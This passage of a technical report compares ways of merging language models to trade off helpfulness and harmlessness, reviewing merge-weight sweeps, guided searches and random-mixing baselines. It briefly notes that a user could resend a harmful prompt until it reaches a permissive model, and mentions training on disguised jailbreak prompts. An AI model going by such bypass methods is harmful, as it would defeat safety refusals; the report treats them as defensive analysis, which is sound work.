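| Answers: complete and relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Answers: factual and complete | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Bone Soup improves on ordinary merging by about 17% on helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparing the ordinary merges only with each other would not have revealed this shortfall, because all 11 were on their own observed front. Bone Soup also falls short of the best possible trade-off. On summaries, a method that states the desired balance in the prompt reached a higher hypervolume, 1.23, though with only six models on its front.

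Curvature may not explain the whole gain. The argument for ordinary merging assumes that each parent is at the peak of its own reward, but some parents in these experiments were not. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on factuality alone, it drifted quickly from its starting point and hit the limit at which training stops. Training on a mixture was more stable and produced better factuality, even though factuality counted for less of the reward. Bone Soup also ends with a step that pushes the finished merge 10% to 50% further from the starting model. That step alone improved the helpful and harmless front, and the paper doesn't describe applying it to ordinary merges. Applying the step to both methods would show how much the mixed rewards contribute.

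*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, adds a theorem for rewards that each fall off equally in all directions but differ in steepness. If the developer merges according to the user's objective weights, merging parents trained on mixed rewards gives a higher weighted score than ordinary merging for at least 70% of the possible weights. But in this setting the ordinary merges already make up the whole front, and the mixed-reward parents lie on the same line. The theorem therefore shows that Bone Soup is better at finding the right merge for a given user, not that it reaches better trade-offs. Better trade-offs require curvatures that differ by direction, as in the two-parameter example.

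With two objectives, Bone Soup still needs two full training runs. Choosing β adds the equivalent of 1.2 more, because the researchers train parents at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for 20% of the usual steps. A larger drawback is that every run needs both rewards, so two organisations can no longer each train a parent using only their own data. The method also can't improve parents that already exist.

### A proof that the best model can lie off the line

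The two-parameter example is not a neural network, but Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that the same failure can occur in one. For some objective weights, the model with the highest weighted reward, after subtracting a penalty for drift, can be one that no weighted average of the parents produces. This can happen when the penalty is the KL divergence, which RLHF and DPO use, and also under many alternatives to it.

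Their construction for KL divergence is small enough to check by hand. A network chooses among three answers, and there are three rewards, each of which is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other two. The starting model gives every answer a probability of one third, and β is 1. The network has two layers and produces one number per answer, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities.

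1. The best model for the first reward produces the numbers (1, 0, 0). The first parent achieves this with a weight of 1 in each layer and zeros elsewhere. The other two parents do the same for their own answers, using different weights.
2. Merge the parents with merge weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which add up to one. The averaging shrinks each parent's weight in both layers, and the layers multiply, so the merged network produces (λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²).
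3. Take a user with objective weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The best model for this user produces (0, 1/3, 2/3), or those numbers with the same constant added to each, since a shared constant doesn't change the probabilities.
4. To match it, λ₂ would have to be at least √(1/3), about 0.58, and λ₃ at least √(2/3), about 0.82. Together they already exceed one, so no merge is the best model.

If the merge weights equal the user's objective weights, the merged model gives the second answer a probability of 30% and the third 42%, while the best model gives them 32% and 45%.

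The proof shows that counterexamples exist, so the coverage hypothesis doesn't follow from the KL penalty alone. It doesn't show that every merge fails, or that the shortfall in a real language model is large. Shi and colleagues point out that merging is exact when the parents differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging their weights is then the same as averaging their log-probabilities, which gives the best model under a KL penalty. The counterexample depends on averaging two layers that multiply each other. Fine-tuning usually changes many such layers, so the exact case is a poor guide to practice, but the error may stay small if the changes are small.

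They also describe a deeper limit, which applies to any method that works only from the finished parents' behaviour. Suppose that training has no penalty for drift and that there are four possible answers. A full reply scores (1, −1) for helpfulness and harmlessness, a refusal scores (−1, 1), and two partial replies score (½, ½) and (0, 0). The helpful parent always gives the full reply and the harmless parent always refuses. The partial reply that scores (½, ½) is the best compromise, but it cannot be identified from the parents' behaviour because neither parent ever gives a partial reply. A KL penalty for drift avoids this, because it leaves every answer with some probability and those probabilities reflect the rewards. If the penalty is very weak, the probabilities of the partial replies may be too close to zero to be much use.

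Training on both objectives avoids the difficulty because the rewards determine which compromise is good. This training can maximise one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, instead of using a weighted sum, as Agnihotri (2025) shows in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*.

### Combining predictions instead of weights

Shi and colleagues propose keeping the parents separate and combining their predictions during generation. Their method, multi-objective decoding, averages the parents' log-probabilities for each possible next token, using the objective weights, and picks the token with the highest average. This applies the compromise formula from the theory of the KL penalty one token at a time, so it is only an approximation.

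Researchers compared combining the parent models' predictions with averaging their weights, using Llama 2 7B models. They used reinforcement learning to train one parent each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Combining predictions gave a better Pareto front for every pair of objectives, including helpfulness and harmlessness. It also generally did better in a separate test with DPO, where one parent learned from judgements of which answer was better and the other from judgements of which was safer, though retraining a model for each balance did slightly better still.

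Combining all three parents with equal weights produced their headline result, a 12.8% higher average reward than merging, but the individual scores show that this was a trade-off.

| Equal weights on three objectives | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Combined predictions | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Combining predictions had a higher weighted score than merging in seven of ten sets of mixed objective weights. Merging scored higher in the three in which helpfulness had the largest weight, either alone or tied with harmlessness at 0.4 each. None of the ten combined systems dominates any of the ten merges, even when the two use different weights. The experiment supports a claim about average reward but gives no example of a Pareto improvement.

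In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues ran the same comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the advantage of combining predictions over merging nearly disappeared, with hypervolumes of 1.08 and 1.06. On helpfulness and humour, combining predictions did slightly worse than merging, at 1.09 against 1.12. Bone Soup's 1.24 was well above both, which suggests that on these tasks how the parent models were trained mattered more than how they were combined.

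In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, merging failed most clearly on a different set of objectives. They used DPO to train three Mistral 7B models for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and stopped training early to see how imperfectly trained models would combine. A reward model then scored all the systems on five qualities.

| System | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
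|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness parent | 66.74 | 66.96 | 75.79 | 40.81 | 44.43 |
| Equal merge of three parents | 65.85 | 66.34 | 75.34 | 39.45 | 41.93 |
| Combined predictions | 67.29 | 67.43 | 75.96 | 41.31 | 45.59 |

If higher is better on all five measures, which may not be true of verbosity, the helpfulness parent dominates the merge, and the combined predictions dominate both. The merge also scored lower than every parent on complexity and verbosity, so connectivity failed too. The differences are small and the test used only 200 prompts, but here a developer would have done better to deploy one of the parents instead of the merge.

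Merging takes less computation than multi-objective decoding, which has to run every parent model. Running two parents of the same size takes about twice the computation of running their merge. Shi and colleagues reduce the extra memory needed by storing each parent as a small set of changes to one shared model, or by spreading the parents over several machines, but each parent still has to make its own prediction. For a service with many users, a small loss of quality may be worth accepting to halve the running cost. Multi-objective decoding is more flexible, though, because the parents only need to divide text into tokens in the same way. Shi and colleagues could therefore combine a 7-billion-parameter model with two 13-billion-parameter ones, which ordinary merging cannot do.

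The result of combining predictions also doesn't depend on how a parent stores its behaviour. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each attention layer multiplies two sets of weights together. Reversing the sign of both sets leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. Shi and colleagues did this to the last two layers of one parent in a question-answering experiment. Merging and combining predictions had performed about equally well before the change, but merging did clearly worse after it. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to flip signs like this, but the test shows that a developer can't tell from two parents' scores, however good, whether their weights will average well.

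*Merge and Guide* offers a compromise between the two approaches. It first builds a Bone Soup merge to write the text. It then trains one value model per objective, a network that estimates how well an answer will score if it continues with a given token, and merges these into a single guide that raises the probability of promising tokens as the merged model writes. With these value models, a developer runs two networks however many objectives there are. Before adopting this design, Xie and colleagues tried guiding one fixed model, but its summaries stayed within a narrow range of trade-offs however strongly the guide pushed, because guidance can only select among tokens that are already reasonably likely under the model.

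### Parents whose weights do not average well

In the two-parameter example, every merge beats the average of its parents' scores. Averaging models sometimes does worse than this and damages abilities that a parent had. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) reported this for mathematics and programming, which are much less likely to conflict than helpfulness and harmlessness.

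The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics examples and another on code, then merged the two at a range of weights. As the code parent's share rose, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, dropped from about 85% to below 50%. Accuracy on a programming test rose, but no merge came close to both parents' best scores at once. They then trained two new parents, one on 70% mathematics and 30% code and the other on the reverse. Merges of these did well on both tests across a wide range of weights.

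Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between the parents in weight space. In their account, training each parent on a single subject moves them so far apart that the straight line between them leaves the region where models perform well, while including some examples of the other subject keeps them close enough to average. Their maps of accuracy for merges of three parents fit this account. Accuracy for merges of single-subject parents was high near the corners of the map and fell quickly towards the middle, but it stayed high throughout when the parents were trained on mixtures.

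Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The code parent scored only about 54% on MATH-500, with a wide spread between repeated evaluations, so adding more of it would lower the mathematics score even without any barrier between the two models. Each mixture-trained parent was trained on both subjects, so its merges start from better parents. Accuracy curves can't fully separate the two explanations. Comparing each merge's score with the straight-line average of its parents' scores would help, as would measuring how far apart the parents are.

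Kim and colleagues also avoided the failure with ordinary linear merging. When they added a third parent trained to follow instructions and searched for good merge weights, the linear merge scored 83.1% on MATH-500. Their full method scored 82.4%, although it had the highest average over five tests. That method works in rounds. Each round trains the parents, scores many merges of them, and uses the scores to adjust each parent's data mixture. The merge with the best average becomes the shared starting model for the next round, which keeps the parents from drifting apart. Because the rounds are short, the method used about 70% to 75% of the ordinary parents' training budget.

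Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a helpful and harmless assistant has to do. They merged a model that answers briefly with one that reasons at length, hoping the result would do either on request. Merges of ordinary parents wrote at similar length largely regardless of the request, following whichever parent had the larger share. Merges of mixture-trained parents kept the two modes distinct. An assistant likewise has to answer some requests fully and refuse others, and a merge that blurred the distinction could refuse harmless questions and answer dangerous ones. Kim and colleagues did not test refusals. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, on models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, and left parents trained by reinforcement learning to future work.

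## Why can a coarse sweep of merge weights not establish a global front?

A merge is on the global front if no model within the stated limits dominates it. Most of those models have never been built, so test results can disprove a claim that a merge is on the front but cannot prove it without further assumptions. Even the simplest merge family, the weighted averages of two parents, has infinitely many members, and a sweep in steps of 0.1 tests eleven of them.

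### What one test can settle

A developer can show that a merge improves on the current assistant by testing only those two models. If the merge dominates the current assistant, it is an improvement regardless of how other merges might score.

Finding one merge that dominates another is enough to refute a claim that the other is on the Pareto front. But no number of failed attempts to find one would prove the claim, because an untested merge could still dominate. The only exception is a model with the highest possible score on both tests, and a merge that gives up some helpfulness for harmlessness doesn't have the highest possible helpfulness score.

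Proofs of optimality exist, but they come from algebra. In *From Parameter to Representation*, Wu, Yang and colleagues improve a merged image classifier by multiplying its final features by a matrix, which brings them closer to the features of the original single-task models. The error for each task is a convex quadratic function of the matrix entries, so they can derive the best matrix for any weighting of the tasks and prove that no other matrix does better. The proof covers only linear corrections to one merged model, judged by feature error. It does not cover classification accuracy, which is what users care about, or corrections to a different merge.

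### Merges between the tested weights

A limit on how fast scores can change would make a sweep much more informative. Suppose that a score changes by at most L points per unit of merge weight and that the tested weights are h apart. Every untested merge is then within h/2 of a tested one, so it can exceed its better tested neighbour by at most

L × h / 2.

With L = 100 and steps of 0.1, the limit is 5 points. If the merges at 0.4 and 0.5 both score 70, one at 0.45 could score up to 75. The limit is tighter when the neighbours differ. If they score 70 and 74, an untested merge between them could score up to 77, which is 3 points above the better one.

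The same reasoning works for helpfulness and harmlessness together. A developer who knew that L was 100 for both could say that every merge in the family scores within 5 points of some tested merge on both objectives. Testing 51 merges, in steps of 0.02, would reduce that margin to 1 point.

Nobody knows L, the maximum rate at which a score changes with merge weight, for language models, and a sweep gives only a minimum for it. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* reports merges of the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The instruction-following score rose by 17.1 points between merge weights of 0.5 and 0.6, so L was at least 171. The merges at 0.6 and 0.8 scored 85.9 and 86.9. With L = 171, a merge between them could score up to 103.5 on a scale that ends at 100, so the bound rules out nothing in this case. Hu and colleagues found an even faster change in safety,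 with a score that moved by 28 points within one step of 0.1.

A measured score may not have a finite L. If a model always picks its most probable next token, a tiny change in its weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one. On a test with 30 questions, each flip moves the score by 3.3 points. Sampling many answers and averaging their scores smooths out these jumps, but the average can still change steeply with the weights.

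A coarse sweep also leaves gaps in the global front even when every merge is on it, as in the earlier example of two bowls with the same shape. The merges at t = 0.2 and t = 0.3 score (87.6, 51.6) and (84.6, 60.6), and the untested merge at t = 0.25 scores (86.25, 56.25). None of the three dominates another. But a developer who needs harmlessness of at least 55 would have to choose t = 0.3 from the sweep, losing 1.65 points of helpfulness compared with t = 0.25.

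### Equal steps in weight and unequal steps in behaviour

Evenly spaced merge weights need not give evenly spaced trade-offs. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, analyse the same problem for objective weights, the w in a weighted sum of two rewards. As w rises from 0 to 1, the best model for each w moves along the front, but at a varying speed. They define

v(w) = the rate at which the best model's pair of scores moves as w changes,

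s(w) = the total distance its scores have moved between 0 and w,

Φ(w) = s(w) / s(1), the share of the front covered so far.

Several training runs give almost the same model where v is small, while a single step in w skips a long stretch of the front where v is large.

A small example shows how uneven this can be. Suppose a model can answer a prompt with a full reply, which earns 1 for helpfulness, or a refusal, which earns 1 for harmlessness. The starting model is equally likely to do either, and the penalty for drifting from it, β, is 0.1. The best model for objective weight w on helpfulness then replies in full with odds of exp((2w − 1)/β) to 1. As w rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the probability of a full reply is below 2% at the first four values and above 98% at the last four. At 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 it is 12%, 50% and 88%. The two middle steps cover about 76% of the range, and the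 other eight cover the rest.

A sweep of merge weights has exactly the same problem when the parents differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging their weights also averages their log-probabilities. In deeper networks, how merge weight affects behaviour is harder to predict, and the theory in *SURF* does not cover it.

The remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose is to choose weights that are evenly spaced along the front:

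1. Train models at evenly spaced objective weights.
2. Measure the distance between the scores of each pair of neighbours, and use these distances to estimate Φ.
3. Choose new weights that divide the estimated length of the front into equal parts.
4. Continue training from the existing models at the new weights, and repeat.

They prove that with N segments the error in Φ falls to a floor proportional to 1/N². The proof relies on strong assumptions: there are two objectives, a change of variables makes both bowl-shaped, and the trade-off never disappears along the front.

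Their experiments also included merges of models trained at the two extremes, which the table compares with models trained at intermediate weights. The gap ratio is the largest distance between neighbouring models divided by the smallest, so 1 means even spacing. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

| Task and measure | Merges | Training at even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt: gap ratio | 1.04 | 17.16 | 1.45 |
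| Treasure hunt: hypervolume (thousandths) | 3.10 | 1.83 | 3.87 |
| Reddit summaries: gap ratio | 161 | 5.89 | 2.93 |
| Reddit summaries: hypervolume | 0.75 | 3.76 | 4.03 |

Even spacing between points on a graph is no evidence of good trade-offs. In the treasure hunt, a simulated task that trades the value of a find against travel time, the merges were almost perfectly evenly spaced but did not lie on the Pareto front.

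On Reddit summaries, where the objectives were quality and factual faithfulness, the merges were badly spaced and much worse overall. Rame and colleagues had found that merging did about as well as multi-objective training on this task, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters and suggest that its size and the short training may explain the poor result. They also scored the summaries in batches of only 64 prompts, so the exact gap ratios are unreliable.

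A developer can sweep the merge weights coarsely and then add tests between the neighbouring weights whose scores are furthest apart. This fills the visible gaps, but it can still miss a better merge between two neighbours with similar scores, because a score can rise and fall again between them.

### More ways to merge the same parents

A sweep of linear averages covers a single line through the space of possible models. A block-wise merge can reach models off that line by dividing the network's layers (36 in Qwen3-4B) into groups and giving each group its own merge weight. Linear merges are the special case in which all these weights are equal. The block-wise front is therefore at least as good as the linear one, but how much better it is cannot be measured from linear merges alone, even with an exhaustive sweep.

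The number of merges in a sweep grows very quickly with the number of parents and separately weighted blocks. With k parents, a sweep in steps of 0.1 covers every way of dividing ten tenths of the weight among them. If blocks are weighted separately, the numbers of choices for each block are multiplied together. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) needed about four minutes on one graphics processor to build a linear merge of two Qwen3-4B models and test it on parts of two benchmarks. The table uses that figure for every merge, although merges of three models took them longer.

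| Family, in steps of 0.1 | Merges | Time at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Two parents | 11 | 44 minutes |
| Three parents | 66 | 4.4 hours |
| Five parents | 1,001 | 2.8 days |
| Two parents, four blocks | 14,641 | 41 days |

Giving each of 36 layers its own weight, with 11 values per weight, would require 11³⁶ merges, a 38-digit number. Smaller steps also increase the number of merges. Steps of 0.02 require 51 merges for one weight and about 6.8 million for four separately weighted blocks.

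Other merge operators produce other families of models. TIES merges do not generally include linear merges as a special case, so neither family's front has to dominate the other's, and a developer would need to search both.

### A guided search of richer merge families

Since no one can test 14,641 merges for every pair of parents, researchers use search methods that choose each test based on earlier results. Agarwal and colleagues' method, MOBO-Merge, uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the merges tested so far. The statistical model predicts how any untested merge would score on each objective and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. MOBO-Merge then tests the merge with the largest expected increase in hypervolume.

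They ran it on two model families, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each family they merged a model trained to follow instructions with one trained for mathematics, then added a third parent for code (for Llama, a more general model with improved coding). The objectives were accuracy at following instructions, school mathematics and programming. None measured harmlessness, so the results concern how to search for good merges, not how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

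The search used 30% of each benchmark's questions. The researchers then retested the merges on each run's observed front using the other 70%. They repeated every search with ten random seeds and compared it with 100 randomly chosen merges. The guided runs had a slightly larger budget, because they included between 4 and 18 initial tests in addition to the 100 guided ones.

The table gives average hypervolumes on the held-out questions, with guided search first and random search second. Only numbers in the same row can be compared.

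| Parents | Linear | TIES | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen models | 0.0659 / 0.0664 | 0.0847 / 0.0739 | 0.0737 / 0.0677 |
| Three Qwen models | 0.0131 / 0.0129 | 0.0184 / 0.0145 | 0.0161 / 0.0144 |
| Two Llama models | 0.1036 / 0.1017 | 0.1145 / 0.0764 | 0.1057 / 0.0879 |
| Three Llama models | 0.0430 / 0.0367 | 0.0429 / 0.0055 | 0.0634 / 0.0289 |

With two parents and linear averaging, random search did as well as guided search, as one would expect with only one free weight, where 100 random tests are about 0.01 apart on average. Three parents and four blocks give eight free weights, and an evenly spaced grid of 100 tests would cover fewer than two values of each. Guided search on the Llama models more than doubled the hypervolume of random search in this setting.

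The richer merge families contained better sets of trade-offs. For three Llama models, block-wise merges reached 0.0634, 47% higher than the 0.0430 for linear merges. For two Qwen models, TIES beat linear averaging by 29%. A sweep of only linear merges, however fine, would have missed these gains.

The random searches also show how far an observed front can fall short of a family front. Every linear merge of the three Llama models is also a block-wise merge, so the best block-wise trade-offs must be at least as good as the best linear ones. Yet 100 random block-wise merges reached a hypervolume of 0.0289, while 100 random linear merges reached 0.0367. A random search of that size was unlikely to find the better block-wise merges.

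Guided search probably missed some too. For two Qwen models, Agarwal and colleagues tried a second rule for choosing what to test next. It gave a slightly higher average hypervolume for four of the six operators, including linear averaging and TIES. The hypervolumes in the table are therefore best read as lower limits on what each family can achieve.

A larger hypervolume does not prove dominance. In one plotted run on two Qwen models, the TIES front did not dominate the linear front. The plot covers a single seed and uses the questions that guided the search, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In the same run, all three operators produced merges that beat both parents on instruction following and mathematics, but no merge did so in the corresponding Llama plot. If the Qwen scores hold on new questions, one such merge is enough to prove an improvement over both parents, even though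 the family front is unknown.

### Predicting merges instead of testing them

A search method of this kind uses a surrogate, a formula that takes far less compute than the tests it replaces. Relying on the surrogate adds an assumption that a plain sweep lacks. If the surrogate describes every merge accurately, a few tests are enough to locate the whole family front.

The simplest useful surrogate is a quadratic. In *MAP*, Li and colleagues add each parent's task vector to the starting model with its own coefficient, c₁, c₂ and so on, and assume that each score has the form

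score = e + b·c + ½ cᵀAc.

Here c is the list of coefficients, and the number e, the vector b and the matrix A come from fitting the formula to measured scores. With N parents, the formula for each score has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 unknown numbers, which is 6 for two parents and 45 for eight. Searching the fitted formulas then takes very little computation, because it doesn't involve building or running any merged models.

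The formula comes from a Taylor expansion around the starting model. It is accurate if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and the scores vary smoothly enough that third-order and higher terms are negligible. The image classifiers that Li and colleagues merged met these conditions well enough for 30 tests to match a direct search that used 200.

The instruction-following scores from the Qwen3-4B interpolation fit the assumption badly. The best-fitting quadratic for the seven scores given earlier predicts about 76 at a merge weight of 0.5 and 77 at 0.6, but the measured scores were 68.8 and 85.9. Even a formula that fits well on average can miss a narrow peak or drop at weights that were not tested.

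Building the predicted merges guards against part of this risk. Li and colleagues built ten merges from a predicted front and found that they scored close to the predictions. This confirmed that those trade-offs were available, but it could not reveal better merges that the formula had wrongly ruled out.

Checking a surrogate against a direct search also becomes harder with more parents. A search of 200 merges with two coefficients covers about 14 values of each, while 1,000 merges with eight coefficients cover only about 2.4. For this reason, Li and colleagues treat the result of a direct search as the true front only for two or three tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimate that the number of tests needed grows in the worst case in proportion to N × 2ᴺ, so eight tasks would need 256 times as many tests as two.

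Their experiment with eight image tasks shows that a search can fail even when suitable merges exist. They looked for merges that kept at least 65% of the single-task model's accuracy on every task. A direct search of 250 merges found none, but the quadratic method found some with the same number of tests. A developer who ran only the direct search might have wrongly concluded that the parents were incompatible.

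*BAMBO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines Bayesian optimisation with separate weights for blocks of layers. It merges Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, aiming for short answers and high accuracy on science and mathematics questions. The method measures how much the parents differ in each layer, then groups the 36 layers into six blocks. It chooses the blocks so that the parents differ by similar amounts in each layer of a block, and no block has too large a share of the total difference. The input and output parts of the network form two more blocks, which leaves eight weights to search instead of 36 or more. This assumes that the layers in a block can share a weight without much loss.

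The block-wise search tested 88 merges, 8 at the start and then 4 in each of 20 rounds. For comparison, the researchers swept the weights of several whole-model operators from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. When they pooled all the results, the observed front contained eight block-wise merges and one from the coarse sweeps. They concluded that even a fine sweep of whole-model weights cannot uncover the true front. To support this, they tested task arithmetic, a whole-model method, as many times as the block-wise search and saw no significant improvement. For task arithmetic, dividing the model into more blocks helped more than testing more whole-model weights.

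However, the merge from the coarse sweeps that remained on the pooled front is evidence against treating the block-wise front as the true one. It came from Breadcrumbs, an operator that discards the largest and smallest changes in each layer, and it had the highest accuracy score of any merge on the pooled front. It got 90% right on the mathematics test, against 86.7% for the best block-wise merges. Chance could easily explain this difference of one question in 30. If the lead is real, a sweep of another operator found a good trade-off that 88 block-wise tests had missed.

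In a revised version of the paper, retitled *AP-BMM*, Chen and colleagues gave each layer its own weight and made the comparison stricter. Their search used 40 tests, while each of five whole-model operators had 80. The search reached a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 1.09 for the best whole-model operator. Even so, 6 of the 15 merges on the pooled front came from whole-model operators.

They also compared four ways of searching the layer-wise merges, all starting from the same eight merges and stopping after 40 tests. The hypervolumes ranged from 1.13 to 1.33, so at least three of the searches stopped well short of the family front. Each search used a single random seed, so the ranking might change on another run. But if the measured scores are accurate, even the best search found an incomplete front, because 4 of the 11 merges on the four searches' pooled front came from the other three.

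### Other parents and other training runs

All of these searches keep the parents fixed. A developer could change the training data, the reward models, the length of training or the random seed, and each change would produce new parents with a new family front. Bone Soup, for example, trains parents on mixtures of rewards, and no sweep of the original parents can find the better merges that result.

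The global front also includes models not made by merging. To prove that a merge is on it, a developer would need an upper bound on what any model within the stated limits could achieve. In the example with two identical bowls, the formulas limit every model's total to 150, so the halfway merge at (75, 75) must be on the front.

Nobody has a formula like this for the helpfulness and harmlessness of a language model. The only certain upper bound is the maximum score on each scale, which is too high to be useful when the objectives conflict. Multi-objective training is a demanding comparison, but merges sometimes beat it, so it is not an upper bound.

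### What a coarse sweep is good for

A coarse sweep is still a sensible way to find a useful model. Testing eleven merges of two small models takes less than an hour, and the developer can stop as soon as one meets the product's requirements. That decision depends on the chosen merge's scores, not on whether an untested weight such as 0.37 would give a slightly better model.

The experiments also suggest that an elaborate search is often unnecessary when the merge weights lie on a line. Agarwal and colleagues gained almost nothing from guided search when they averaged two models, and Chen and colleagues found no significant improvement from a much finer sweep of task arithmetic. Neither result rules out sudden changes between tested weights. If results change greatly between two neighbouring weights, especially in safety, a developer should test the weights between them before choosing a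 merge nearby.

A developer with time for 100 tests would probably gain more from trying another operator or a few blocks than from reducing the weight step from 0.1 to 0.01. The search method becomes important when there are more parameters to set. For the three Llama models, TIES with guided search did as well as linear averaging, but TIES with random weights had about a seventh of the hypervolume of random linear merges.

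## What must a merged model beat to count as a Pareto improvement?

Every claim of Pareto improvement compares the merged model with a baseline, and the strength of the claim depends on which baseline the developer picks. It is usually easy to find some model that a merge beats. The table lists eight claims a developer could make, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about the merge | What the developer has to show |
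|---|---|
| It extends the observed front | No tested model does at least as well on every objective |
| It beats random mixing | It dominates at least one random mixture of its parents |
| It dominates one parent | It is at least as good as that parent on every objective and better on one |
| It dominates both parents | The same, for each parent |
| It dominates the best alternative of equal cost | The same, for the strongest model that another method could produce on the same budget |
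| Its method's front dominates another method's | For every model on the other front, some merge dominates it |
| It is optimal in its family | No merge in the family dominates it, tested or untested |
| It is globally optimal | No model within the stated limits dominates it |

The order is rough because, for some pairs of claims, neither implies the other. A merge that dominates both parents also beats random mixing, and a globally optimal merge is also optimal in its family. But a merge that dominates both parents can still lose to a model trained from the start on both kinds of data, and a merge that is optimal in its family may not dominate either parent.

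Apart from measurement error, a finite number of tests can settle the first four claims and the sixth. The fifth also depends on which alternatives the developer thought to build. The last two concern models that nobody has built, so no sweep can establish them.

### The straight line between the parents

The simplest rival to a merge needs no merging. The developer keeps both parents and sends each prompt to the harmless parent B with probability p, and otherwise to the helpful parent A. If A scores a on some prompt and B scores b, the expected score on that prompt is (1 − p)a + pb. Averaging over all the prompts in a test gives

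expected score = (1 − p) × (A's score) + p × (B's score).

The same p applies to every objective, so the mixture's expected scores lie on the straight line between the parents' scores, a fraction p of the way from A to B. As p goes from 0 to 1, the mixture reaches every point on that line.

*RouterBench* (2024), a benchmark for systems that choose which language model should answer each prompt, uses a random mix of models as a baseline. This "zero router" picks models in the proportions that give the best expected quality for a given cost. A routing system that can't beat it gains nothing from choosing models based on the prompt.

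Suppose again that parent A scores 90 on helpfulness and 30 on harmlessness, parent B scores the reverse, and a merge scores 65 on both. The random mixture with the same harmlessness sends about 58% of prompts to B and scores only 55 on helpfulness. The merge dominates that mixture, so it lies above the line between the parents. It does not dominate either parent, because it is 25 points less helpful than A and 25 points less harmless than B. To dominate A, it would need to score at least 90 on helpfulness. Someone who wants the most helpful model available should still choose A, even though the merge lies above the line.

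A merged model needs to dominate only one mixture of its parents. If neither parent dominates the other, changing the proportions of a mixture improves one objective and worsens another, so no mixture dominates another. Once the merge dominates one mixture, no other mixture can dominate the merge, because it would then also dominate the first mixture.

Model C from the first worked example, at (55, 55), fails this test because the halfway mixture scores (60, 60) and dominates it, even though C is on the observed front of the five models. A place on the observed front comes first in the table because it doesn't account for what a developer could achieve by alternating between two models.

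Random mixing has drawbacks in a deployed product. The formula holds for scores that are averages over prompts, such as a refusal rate, but not for worst cases. Someone seeking a dangerous answer could resend the same prompt until it reached the more permissive parent. If 92% of prompts go to a parent that would refuse and 8% to one that would comply, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 57% of the time. The developer also has to keep both parents in memory, although only one runs for each prompt. A merge that only matches the line may therefore be more practical than random mixing, but it doesn't offer a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

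### Merging a model that recognises harm with one that refuses it

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, report enough scores to run this comparison on real merges. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-following model. They trained one on CARES, a set of medical prompts, to classify prompts by harmfulness on a four-level scale, and the other on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

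The researchers used four methods to merge the two parents with equal weights, and measured three percentages: accuracy at recognising the level of harm, refusal of adversarial prompts, and compliance with benign prompts. The last column of the table, calculated from the parents' scores, gives the random mixture that refuses as many adversarial prompts as the merge does.

| Model | Recognition | Refusal | Benign compliance | Random mixture with equal refusal |
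|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | |
| Linear | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | (6.8, 81.1, 75.9) |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 | (6.7, 81.2, 75.8) |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | (5.9, 82.2, 75.5) |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | (3.2, 85.3, 74.6) |

For the linear merge, the calculation starts from refusal. The mixture has to send a share

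p = (81.1 − 0.8) / (88.0 − 0.8) ≈ 0.921

of prompts to the refusal parent. Its recognition is then 77.0 − 0.921 × 76.2, or about 6.8, and its benign compliance is 100.0 − 0.921 × 26.2, or about 75.9. The linear merge beats this mixture by about 6 points on recognition and 5 on benign compliance. The SLERP merge beats its counterpart by similar margins.

TIES scores lower than its counterpart on both of the other scores, so a developer would do better to alternate between the parents. DARE-TIES does worse still, because the refusal parent alone dominates it, matching it on recognition and scoring higher on refusal and benign compliance.

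Of these six models, only DARE-TIES is off the observed front. TIES is on it because it complies with slightly more benign prompts than the refusal parent and refuses slightly more adversarial prompts than the linear and SLERP merges. A developer could therefore truthfully report that TIES extends the observed front, even though a random mixture dominates it.

The linear merge also shows how the line test differs from the connectivity hypothesis, which compares a merge at weight t only with the mixture at p = t. The equal merge scores well below the halfway mixture (38.9, 44.4, 86.9) on recognition and benign compliance, so the connectivity hypothesis fails here. The merge still lies above the line because it scores somewhat better than a mixture that sends 92% of the prompts to the refusal parent.

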